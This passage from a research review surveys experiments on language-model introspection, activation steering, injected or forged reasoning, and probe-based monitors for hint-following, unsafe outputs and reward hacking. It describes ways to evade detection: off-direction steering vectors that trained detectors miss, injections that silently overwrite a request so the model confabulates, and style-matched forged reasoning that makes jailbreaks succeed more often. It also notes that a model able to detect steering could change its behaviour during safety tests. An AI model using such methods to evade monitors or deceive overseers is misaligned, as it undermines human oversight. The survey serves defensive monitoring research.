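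### The bias towards yes

An injection might make a model say yes more often regardless of the question. Since the right answer on every injection trial is yes, such a bias would look like detection.

In at least one small model, a general shift toward answering "yes" explains the whole effect. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected an injected thought, and measured its raw score for "YES" minus its raw score for "NO". Without an injection, the difference was −3.96, so the model preferred "NO". The strongest injections at the first layer raised the difference by 3.19. If any rise counts as detection, the model was right 97% of the time. But the same injections raised the difference by 3.22 on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength,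 the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same result for this model.

Larger models do better on this control. At strength 2, injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, and Lederman and Mahowald also found little general bias in their models. They then tried questions closer to the injection prompt. At a layer and strength where Qwen reported many injections, it also answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% of coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it was as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself. Reports about itself were more common than all of these false claims only at some layers, so bias from the wording probably accounts for part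 of the 54%.

Uncertainty may also contribute to the "yes" answers. In experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, injections barely changed the answers to plain factual questions, but they raised the probability of "yes" by up to 26 points on confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest rise on the question about injection was 39 points, but with several of the prompts, the answers to the confusing questions shifted more than the answer to that question.

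Researchers can avoid the bias toward yes by asking a question that can't be answered with yes. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. Llama 3.1 8B, whose yes answers were pure bias, chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities were limited to injections in the first few layers and had disappeared by the middle of the model. The researchers attribute this to later injections leaving the model too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer.

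In the ten-sentence test, however, the model's reply already began "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so it never had to decide whether there was one. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the model a prompt with ten labelled tokens and asked it to name the one with the injection or answer "none". They averaged the results over six ways of labelling the tokens.

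| Model | Named the right token | False positives on clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 12% |

These models clearly have some information about where the injection was. The results are probably better than they would be for arbitrary concepts, because the researchers used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. The false positive rate depended heavily on the labels. Llama reported an injection in 87% of clean trials when the labels were digits in shuffled order, compared with 3% when they were the letters A to J in order.

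Zou and colleagues also found that separate parts of the model determine whether it reports an injection and which position it names. After they reset the outputs of 32 attention heads to their values from a clean run, the models answered "none" more often, even when other heads still carried information about the position. Macar and colleagues found instead that feed-forward steps mattered most, rather than any single attention head, so the mechanism may vary with the model or the task.

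Another control is to inject random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. With random vectors, accuracy stayed below chance in Zou and colleagues' test, and there was almost no effect in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' test, so vector length alone does not explain the reports. But *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that vectors of the same length can disrupt the model's processing by different amounts. A concept vector may be easier to notice because it disrupts the processing more.

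### An injection, or just an odd prompt?

Lindsey's test cannot show whether a model can tell an injection from a harmless but unusual prompt, because the model's activations are unusual only in the trials with an injection.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a third kind of trial. They left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both passed the original test, with few false positives on ordinary prompts, but they often reported these new prompts as injections too.

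The models may have had no better answer to give, so Singh and colleagues also let them choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no intervention. Llama then scored near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention. The researchers concluded that the reports could reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They did not conclude that models cannot make the distinction, and they expect that training could teach it.

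Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can still count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and could not have come from the text. That disagreement is about what to call the ability, and false positives matter more for monitoring. A user may legitimately write a story about a character obsessed with lighthouses, and a model that reports an injection in response has raised a false alarm. The reports of zero false positives rest on clean trials with ordinary prompts, which would not reveal this problem.

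### Training a model to report steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven open models to report injections. They added small trainable matrices to each model and left its original weights fixed. The training used vectors for 500 concepts, added at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the model. In half of the injection examples, the model had to report the concept. The other half included misleading prompts, random vectors and prompts with no injection. They also trained on an equal amount of ordinary instruction data to try to preserve the models' other skills.

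They then tested 121 concepts that were not in the training data, at four strengths.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Names the concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
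| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

Every trained model had a false-positive rate of 0% in this test, which included 125 clean trials. A separate test on Gemma 2 9B varied which token received the injection and found false-positive rates of 6% for the first token, 4% for a middle token and 5% for the last. Injection position cannot explain the difference between the tests, because clean trials have no injection, and the last-token case used the same model, layer and position as the main test. If the true rate were 5%, 125 clean trials would produce no errors only about once in 600 attempts, so the two tests probably differed in some other way, such as the prompts or the trained copy of the model. The 0% rate is therefore better treated as a best case.

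Other results also varied between tests. Llama 3 8B detected 43% of injections in the main test, but 88% at the same depth in a separate test that covered different layers. Gemma, when trained on injections a quarter of the way through the model, reported an injection in every trial that had none.

### Why some vectors go unreported

The trained models learned to report a particular family of vectors. Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed vectors for the same concepts by ten other methods, scaled them to the usual length and injected them into Gemma. They compared each with the training vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

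| How the vector was computed | Similarity to training vectors | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The cause is that the changes produced by injecting different concepts turn towards one shared direction in later layers. Just after the injection, the differences between steered and clean activations pointed in various directions, but over later layers their similarity to the shared direction rose from about 0.2 to 0.75. A single matrix and a constant offset predicted most of this turn for concepts that were not used to fit them. Adding the predicted difference at the last layer made the model as likely to report an injection as full steering did, while adding the original concept vector there did not.

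The later layers turn a vector similar to the training vectors into the direction that produces a report. They don't do this for a vector that points elsewhere, however long it is. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.29 to the training direction has only about 8% of its squared length along that direction. The training data reinforced this selectivity, because the correct response to a random vector was to deny an injection. After training, Gemma denied an injection for 94% of random vectors.

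A vector computed from principal components would almost always escape detection, so an attacker could use one if it still had the intended effect on the model. Text can also interfere with the model's reports. Gemma's accuracy at naming the injected concept fell to 70% when the system prompt set up a conversation about another topic.

### The cost in capability, and the gap between detection and resistance

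Learning to report injections made the models worse at other tasks. Gemma's scores fell most, from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that detection has to alter the layers after the injection, which also hold the knowledge and skills needed for other tasks. Scaling the added matrices to 70% strength raised Gemma's mathematics score to 66.5% but reduced detection from 95% to 77%.

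Models were easier to steer after they had been trained to detect steering. For each of 150 factual questions, the researchers computed a vector to steer the model towards a specific wrong answer, then counted how often the model gave that answer. The steering success rate rose after training in all five models, from 14% to 40% in Gemma and from 24% to 29% in the smaller Qwen model.

This is partly because of how the test counts success. Strong steering often made the untrained models produce nonsense, which does not count as the targeted wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly.

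This cannot explain the results on harmful requests. The researchers steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards compliance with 100 such requests. Without steering, the untrained model complied with 1% and the trained one with 23%, so the training had weakened its refusals. At the highest steering strength, they complied with 19% and 55%. Steering added 18 points to the untrained model's rate and 32 to the trained one's.

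Fonseca Rivera and Africa offer two explanations for the trained models' extra vulnerability. One is that many kinds of fine-tuning erode refusals and factual recall, even with ordinary instruction data mixed in. The other is that the circuit that turns a vector into a report does not remove the vector, which still affects the answer. Their training rewarded correct reports but not correct answers under steering. Because they compared the trained models only with untrained ones, the results do not show how much of the extra vulnerability comes from learning to detect rather than from fine-tuning in general. Comparing them with a model trained for as long on instruction data alone would help separate the two.

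### Self-report or an outside detector

A probe that separates steered activations from clean ones shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A correct report shows that the injection changed the model's answer through its own later layers. This matters for safety tests that use steering, for example to stop a model from acting on a suspicion that it is being tested. As Fonseca Rivera and Africa point out, a model that can detect steering could adjust its behavior in response, and the test would no longer measure what its designers intended. Even a perfect outside detector would not show whether the model can do this.

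Self-report is also open to a customer with nothing but a chat window, though the answer will depend heavily on how they ask.

An outside detector can find evidence missing from the model's answer, as the logit lens did in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The detector can check every run without adding a question to the conversation, and the operator can choose its threshold. Comparing a run with a trusted copy of the model, as described in the previous section, would also avoid the false alarms that Singh and colleagues found.

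Self-report is also weak because anyone who can write to a model's activations can change its report. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident when asked whether it had meant to say it. When Lindsey instead injected the vector for "bread" into the activations for the original sentence before the forced reply, the model accepted the word as its own more often and invented reasons for having thought of it. Injecting the vector after the forced word did not have this effect.

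## Tampering experiments: overwritten requests and edited or forged reasoning

An attacker who can write to a reasoning model's activations can change which request the model works on. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, by the independent researcher Yang Ou, tested this on six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Ou's injections overwrote the model's internal record of the user's request, whereas those in the previous section added a stray concept.

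### The cellphone and the quark

Each prompt asked for a haiku about one of eight subjects uncommon in haiku, such as a cellphone, a quark or a blockchain. Ou recorded each model's activations when it was about to write about a different subject, then added the part specific to that subject to the model's activations while it processed the prompt. Ou added nothing while the models wrote their reasoning and answers.

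In one example, the prompt was "Write a haiku about a cellphone" and the injected subject was a quark. The model reasoned that it needed to write a haiku about a quark, and wrote one. When asked to quote the request word for word, it answered "a haiku about a quark". Across eight pairs of subjects and six models, the quoted request named the injected subject in 47 of 48 cases. Two of the models nearly always ran out of space before finishing a clean poem. Of the 96 scored answers from the other four, 95 were about the injected subject.

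Ou then added a sentence to the prompt saying that something was off and that the user had asked for a haiku about a cellphone. The model reasoned that the user wanted a quark but might be confused, decided to acknowledge the correction, and wrote the same poem about a quark. The other warnings did little better:

| Warning in the prompt | Injected subject only | Both subjects | True subject only | Neither |
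|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Names the true subject | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| Asks the model to reread the request | 77% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| Says that something is off | 80% | 10% | 4% | 5% |

The three poems for each case nearly always agreed, so the 96 poems in each row amount to about 32 independent cases. Even so, the 95% confidence intervals for recovery stay below 8%.

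The warnings hardly ever corrected an injected request, but they could correct a written one. In a control on one model, Ou replaced the injection with a written request for the wrong subject and kept the warning that named the right one. The model followed the warning in 6 of 8 cases.

Only 29% of 72 warned reasoning texts from one model invented a story about the user, like the one in the example. In these stories, the user had done something such as correcting themselves. The rest of the texts just asserted the injected subject. The share with an invented story rose from 8% under the vague warning to 46% under the warning that named the true subject.

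A correction in a later message worked better. In single examples with injected instructions, such as to write in French or to reply with a sonnet, the model defended itself when asked whether that was the request. When the next message stated the actual request, the model produced the right output, but in its reasoning it treated the correction as the user changing their mind. A user could therefore correct the answer without anyone learning that the model had been altered.

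Recovery is also uncommon under ordinary steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards features unrelated to the question, such as body positions when the question was about probability. Llama-3.3-70B broke off, started again and improved its answer in 3.8% of replies, or 14.8% when prompted to watch for going off topic. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering, so in this setting a restart was a rare but reliable sign of interference. A restart would be weaker evidence in a reasoning model, which often corrects itself in normal use.

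Much of this self-correction seems to be a response to the off-topic text itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. Steering appears to make the model worse at detecting the errors that steering causes.

### What an overseer would see

The reasoning text contains no sign of tampering, and comparing the poem with the prompt shows only that something went wrong. Ou gave the warned failures to Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking without revealing the injection, and asked whether the model was modified or undertrained. All three blamed ordinary faults, such as shuffled training data, when the wrong subjects followed a regular pattern, but called the defect deliberate when the pattern was random. In the random case, Claude also rated steering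 a strong candidate explanation. The demonstration covered one set of cases and provided no error rates.

Ou argues that nothing in a saved transcript distinguishes an edited run from a clean one. That seems too strong for these cases, because a clean copy of the model would rarely answer a request for a cellphone poem with one about a quark, and an operator could use the copy to measure how improbable the recorded answer is. A simpler check is to compare the quoted request with the logged prompt. The two conflicted in 47 of 48 cases, and a clean model should have no trouble copying one short sentence. The check was less informative when the prompt contained a warning. In those runs, the quotation mentioned the true subject in 90 cases, but the poem still failed to follow it in 83 of them.

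The injection did change the model's attention. An attention step gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes, and an overseer can plot these weights. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the injection raised the weight on the true subject to between 2.0 and 3.4 times its value in a clean run. Without a clean run of the same prompt for comparison, the higher weight looks like careful reading of the request, and Ou points out that an attacker will not supply one. The operator could get a clean run from the trusted copy described earlier, but that copy would also expose the injection directly, so the attention weights would add little.

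The extra attention also had no effect on the answer. When Ou blocked attention to the true subject in clean runs, the poems lost that subject every time. When Ou blocked it in injected runs, every poem was still about the injected subject. Attention weights therefore don't show which token an answer depends on.

Circuit attribution, which traces an output back to the parts of the model that produced it, can also look normal after an injection. Ou tested this with the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads normally complete it by attending to "Mary" and copying the name. After an injection taken from the same sentence with "Alice" in it, those heads still attended to "Mary" at 100% to 120% of their usual strength. But the two Qwen models tested gave "Alice" as their top answer in at least five of six cases.

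An attribution that records only where the heads attend would miss this. But in the same experiment, Ou converted what the heads wrote to the residual stream into words and found that it had switched from "Mary" to "Alice". A random vector of equal size was easier to spot because it made the heads' attention to "Mary" collapse.

The logit lens, the layer-by-layer vocabulary readout from the previous section, exposed the injected subject. "Quark" appeared in the model's middle layers while it processed a request about a cellphone, and "cellphone" was much harder to read. To detect tampering this way, the overseer has to know that nobody asked about a quark, which is easy here but much harder if the attacker injects an open-ended instruction. Ou gives no recall or false-positive rate for this method.

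Harmless prompts could cause false alarms. G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that a chat model asked to "think of a food" had largely settled on one before it wrote its first word. A logit lens on such a run might well show a food the user never mentioned.

The distance from normal activations is the least certain signal. Ou says that the injected activations lie outside the region that natural ones occupy, but gives no measurement and expects a subtler injection to shrink the distance. With conventional concept vectors at high strength, 26 of 32 combinations of subject pair, layer and strength produced repetitive nonsense, and the other six kept the true subject. Ou's injection produced fluent poems about the wrong subject. This is indirect evidence that it moved the activations less far from normal than strong steering does, which would make it harder to catch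 with an anomaly detector.

### Why Lindsey's models noticed

The Claude models in the previous section sometimes reported an injected concept. In another test, Lindsey injected the vector for an unrelated word while the model processed a sentence, then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. At moderate injection strengths, Opus 4.1 could do both, but Ou's models could not copy a six-word request.

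Ou attributes the difference to what each injection changed. Lindsey added a concept but left the record of the input intact, so the model could notice that the concept did not belong. Ou's injection changed the record itself, so a model that checks its work against that record will find no mismatch.

An experiment by G. and Lindsey supports this explanation. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. When the user asked it to think of a food and the researchers started the answer with "Haggis is", the model usually reported the interference. Across five subject areas, the probability of a report was between 56% and 99%. They then replaced what the model had stored about the user's words with what it had stored for a prompt that did ask about haggis. The probability fell to 16% in one area and below 1% in the other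 four.

The replacement also worked in reverse. In all eight areas they tried, the researchers could make the model disown an answer on a topic it had chosen itself by changing the stored request to name a different topic. The model's report depended on comparing its answer with a stored version of the request, so anyone able to edit that version could make the model either accept or disown the answer. Lindsey's "bread" experiment fits the same pattern, since an injection before the forced word made Opus 4.1 more likely to accept the word as intended.

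The two sets of experiments also differ in their tests and models. Lindsey asked directly about injections, while Ou mostly scored whether a warning restored the right answer, and a model could fail that test even if it had noticed something. Ou leaves open whether the result carries over to frontier models. A non-reasoning Qwen model of 7 billion parameters showed the effect only weakly, so the training matters. Running both kinds of injection on the same model would show how much of the difference in results comes from the type of injection.

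### Edits to the written reasoning

A model may fail to notice an edit to the chain of thought, even though the edit is visible in the text. Napa and colleagues tested this on graduate-level science questions, a broad set of exam questions and 30 competition mathematics problems. Models warned of possible tampering scored only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference was often not statistically significant, even for drastic edits. When the entire second half of the reasoning was deleted, most results on the science and exam questions were no better than chance.

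Models did best at spotting a sentence about the Amazon rainforest inserted into an unrelated problem. When told that a step had been inserted and asked which one, they found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on the exam questions. For a deleted or paraphrased step, the rate was in the low single digits. When Napa and colleagues replaced the rainforest sentence with a less obvious one, which was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the previous step, accuracy at detecting an edit fell below chance.

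The models were no better at detecting edits to their own reasoning than edits to another model's. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were detecting oddities in the text rather than departures from what they would have written.

Frontier models can do better. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about trivial preferences, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option and asked the model whether it had written everything attributed to it. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall (the share of tampered cases the model caught) and the share of untouched cases it correctly claimed as its own. Guessing gives 50%.

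Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% on inserted reasoning. Since it never disowned untouched text, this score means it detected about 35% of the insertions. The strongest prompting raised detection to 95%, but warning the model in advance also increased false positives. Customers cannot write Claude's real reasoning, so the experiment used a marked block of reasoning in the visible reply, and the result may not carry over to hidden reasoning.

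Whether a model detected inserted text was largely separate from whether it resisted it. When Wang and colleagues inserted the start of the answer, Opus 4.5 disowned the text but still went along with it in 28% of cases. When they inserted reasoning, in 25% of cases it returned to its usual preference without disowning the text. Detection depended more on the style of the inserted text, while the direction of the argument mattered more for resistance. Having another model rephrase the inserted reasoning made Anthropic's models much more likely to disown it, but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it.

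Results on longer transcripts were less reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 classified nearly all the foreign turns in records of programming tasks as not its own, but it did the same with most of its own successful ones. Opus 4.5 classified 88% of transcripts in which an assistant had misbehaved as not its own, but Wang and colleagues had no comparable transcripts written by Opus 4.5, so the false-positive rate is unknown. In another test, their software had accidentally added hidden formatting marks to another model's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the marks as evidence, and removing them changed its answers substantially.

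Models also rarely mention tampering unless asked. When Wang and colleagues replaced single turns in existing conversations, Opus 4.6 could distinguish replaced turns from original ones with an AUROC of 0.80 if asked. When simply told to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replacement.

### Swapped words and the model's surprise

An attacker can also change the output while the model is writing it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word such as "scarf", then let the model continue from the altered text. It ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 open models and used three other language models to judge the replies. It did not ask the models about tampering, so there is no chance level to compare the results with.

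Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies mentioned the odd word. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies said that a word had been substituted, and no model exceeded 1.3%. In 62% to 97% of replies, the answer became incoherent or fixated on the word. Replies that mentioned it usually gave an innocent explanation, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

Cetoli nevertheless measured a change in surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token it then produced. Over the eight tokens after a swap, average surprisal was higher than in a clean answer for all 19 models. The size of the rise did not predict which models would comment. It was largest in gpt-oss-20B, which flagged 13% of replies, and about a third as large in Qwen2.5-14B, which flagged 46%.

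G. and Lindsey found a related signal for text that another model had written. They measured entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about its next token:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the possible tokens, and p is the probability of each. Each of the five chat models in the comparison had lower entropy while processing its own answers than while processing any other model's. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

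In Llama-3.1-70B's activations, the directions that tracked surprise and entropy in the model's own replies were almost at right angles to those for replies from a small Qwen model in the same chat format. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of the output, so at least part of this signal affects the model's behavior. The model's explicit report that someone had written part of its answer used other directions, which could explain why a model can register an edit internally without reporting it.

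These measurements might indicate foreign text in the model's turn, but they are averages over whole answers, so one changed digit might barely affect them. Harmless changes also affect them. When G. and Lindsey told Llama to take on a persona, its entropy rose slightly even on text it had written in that persona. Anything unexpected in a document could also briefly raise surprisal. A detector based on either measure would need a threshold set using unusual but harmless text as well as ordinary answers.

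### Role probes

Reasoning can also be forged in an untrusted part of the input, such as the user's message. Chat models receive their input as one stream of tokens, with tags that mark each part as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes to measure which of these roles a model's activations represent for a piece of text.

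Ye and colleagues trained linear probes on passages of web text, using five versions of each passage, tagged as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probes could distinguish them only by the tag's effect on the activations. Ordinary conversations would not work as training data, because text tagged as reasoning also sounds like reasoning, and a probe could learn the style and ignore the tag. At each layer, a probe gives every token a probability for each role, and the probability of the reasoning role is the token's "CoTness".

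They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, under three sets of tags.

| Tags on the conversation | Average CoTness of the model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| All text tagged as the user's | 85% |

With correct tags, the user's text scored an average of 3% on the probe and the model's final answer 5%, so the probe could separate the roles. Removing the reasoning's tag or using the wrong one made almost no difference to its score. The probe was therefore responding to style, although it could have learned only from tags. Ye and colleagues infer that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in the same way, and that style overrides the tag when the two conflict. They found a similar pattern for user-style text in 200 conversations on each of four models with 20 to 120 billion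 parameters.

CoTness also predicted whether forged reasoning would work. Ye and colleagues measured it in 626 attempts to get help with harmful requests, half with reasoning in the target model's style and half with the same argument reworded to remove that style. In the group with the lowest CoTness, 9% of attempts succeeded, compared with 90% in the group with the highest. CoTness averaged 79% for the forged reasoning in the model's style, higher than the 68% for the model's real reasoning. Rewording the forged reasoning reduced its average CoTness to 29% and its success rate from 61% to 10%.

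Because the researchers changed the style on purpose, the experiment is good evidence that style contributes to success. It is weaker evidence that predicting success requires activations, because much of the rise from 9% to 90% may reflect the difference between the original and reworded versions, which a text-only classifier could also detect.

Ye and colleagues leave open whether a mismatch between a passage's tag and its probe reading could be used to flag attacks. An attacker could lower the reading by changing the passage's style, but in these tests that also removed most of the attack's effect. False alarms are a more obvious problem, because a user who pastes in a model's earlier reasoning and asks the model to find the mistake would produce the same mismatch.

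## Probe experiments on chains of thought: biased, unsafe and mistaken reasoning

Even when a model writes all of its own reasoning, a hint in the prompt, earlier fine-tuning or an ordinary mistake can push it towards a bad answer. Researchers have trained probes to detect each of these. The text determines the activations, so a reader with unlimited compute could match any probe. The practical question is whether probes beat the text monitors that an operator could afford to run.

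### Answers moved by a hint

When a model gives the answer that a hint suggested, it may have followed the hint or chosen that answer anyway. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) separated the two by asking each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. It labelled a case "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option and "aligned" if the model chose that option both times. The hint was a sentence attributing the answer to an expert, an earlier turn in which the model seemed to have given the answer, or an XML tag marking one option as correct. The three models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 4 to 8 billion parameters.

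For the expert and tag hints, they dropped every case whose reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". One probe read the activation just before the first reasoning token, and another at the last. Both were nonlinear, which usually worked better here than a linear probe. The text baseline was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that received the question, the reasoning, the answer and a description of how the hint worked.

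The probe at the end of the reasoning separated motivated from aligned cases better than GPT-5-nano did, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a small one for Llama. The probe at the start did about as well as GPT-5-nano, although the probed model had not yet written anything. It also had some success distinguishing motivated cases from all others, including those where the model later ignored the hint (AUROC 0.65 to 0.82).

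A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on where in the reasoning it is applied. In one test on Qwen, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to recover which of four options an expert hint had named. In a middle layer, accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, and rose back to 95% by the end.

Answer correctness is a likely confounder in these results. The hints pointed to every option in turn, so on questions that a model can answer unaided, aligned cases mostly have a correct hint and motivated cases mostly have a wrong one. A detector that only identified wrong answers would score well. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues ran into this problem when they built a similar test for *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*. When their hints could be wrong, text monitors reached an AUROC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the answer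 was right. A stronger monitor than GPT-5-nano might therefore have matched the probes.

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate probe for each combination of model, question set and hint type, and tested each one on new questions of the same kind. An operator would not know the form of the hint in advance, and the experiment does not show whether a probe trained on expert hints would detect a hint hidden in a tag.

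### Unsafe endings

Fine-tuning a model on mathematical reasoning can unintentionally weaken its refusals. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, studied five open models that developers had trained this way. Given a harmful request, such a model might reason that the request is illegal and it should not help, then give instructions anyway. The researchers tried to predict from the reasoning whether the model would refuse or give an unsafe answer, as judged by the automatic grader that came with each set of harmful requests.

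The linear probe read last-layer activations, compressed to 50 numbers each, at the final token of a reasoning sentence. On 60 test cases, a probe trained on 100 examples did better than seven computer science graduate students and GPT-4.1. Students who had studied the 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had not. Judging from interviews afterwards, they seemed to have picked up on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning.

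The table compares the probe with the best text method on held-out prompts from StrongReject, one of the three request sets. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct. PR-AUC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Both metrics use safe answers as the positive class, so neither gives the false-positive rate for detecting unsafe answers.

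| Model | F1, probe | F1, best text method | PR-AUC, probe | PR-AUC, best text method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69 | 52 | 73 | 59 |
| s1.1-14B | 55 | 47 | 59 | 58 |
| s1.1-32B | 75 | 67 | 83 | 77 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56 | 44 | 53 | 53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58 | 52 | 54 | 61 |

The probe had the higher F1 on all five models, but on PR-AUC it clearly led on only two and was behind on one. Some of its F1 advantage may therefore come from a better threshold. Most of the text methods were also at a disadvantage because they had learned to recognise harmful text, not to predict what answer would follow it. But ModernBERT, a text classifier that Chan and colleagues did train for this task, had a lower F1 than the best of the other text methods on all five models.

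The paper also tested how early the probe works by applying it to truncated reasoning. On the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model, F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end, and the paper concludes that reliable prediction needs about half of the reasoning. Probes trained only on complete reasoning predicted later outcomes better than probes trained for each distance ahead, which suggests that the outcome is often determined early. Part of the early signal probably comes from the request itself, since a model refuses some requests more readily than others.

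### Reading the whole trace

A single token is a poor place to read whether an answer will be harmful. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, compared readouts on seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using labels that a harm classifier called WildGuard gave to the models' answers. Probes that read only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.72. Averaging over all tokens raised this to 0.91, and max-pooling raised it to 0.93. Max-pooling keeps the highest value that each number z in the probe's internal layer has reached up to token t:

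z_t = max(z₁, z₂, …, z_t)

The last-token readings also jumped by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a monitor that used them would have kept changing its classification.

Three language models that judged the same reasoning as text had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.88. The paper describes these judges as receiving only the reasoning, whereas the probes also covered the prompt, which may explain part of the probes' lead. Probes trained on labelled messages from existing datasets, with each message placed in a template asking whether it was harmful, did almost as well as probes trained on each probed model's own reasoning and answers. They may mostly be recognising harmful content, which a text monitor can also do.

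Activations would be most useful when the reasoning looks safe but the answer is unsafe, or the reverse. These mismatches occurred in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the max-pooled probe caught only about 40% of the mismatches.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also recorded the probe's score after every token. They gave a second classifier features of the resulting trajectory, such as where the score settled and how much it fluctuated. This classifier brought no significant improvement on the mismatched cases, but it helped on unfamiliar data. Probes trained on one harm dataset and tested on another, Aegis, had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.88 on the Qwen and Llama models but only 0.31 and 0.46 on the two Gemma models, which is worse than guessing. The trajectory classifier scored 0.79 to 0.86 on all seven models without labelled examples from Aegis,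 and 0.85 to 0.93 with them.

### Reward hacking

A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring, for instance by filling an answer with phrases that a grader likes. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a detector that scores every token for reward hacking. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They passed the activations through sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a small number of active features, and trained linear probes on these features to tell which version had produced the activations. The detector averages the probes' probabilities over tokens and layers and flags an answer if the average is at least 0.5.

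To get new data, Wilhelm and colleagues fine-tuned more versions on mixtures containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples. The average score rose with the share of these examples, though it levelled off in Qwen. When the models answered directly, the detector's flags agreed with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers with an F1 between 0.76 and 0.95.

GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, so there was no text baseline, and the test cannot show that activations reveal hacks that a reader of the text would miss. The training labels are a larger problem because they were based on which fine-tuning a model had received. Every token from the reward-hacking version counted as hacking, even in a harmless answer. The probes could have learned the style of the training examples, and the mixtures don't rule this out because they came from the same two datasets. The detector may work best for checking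 what a model was trained on.

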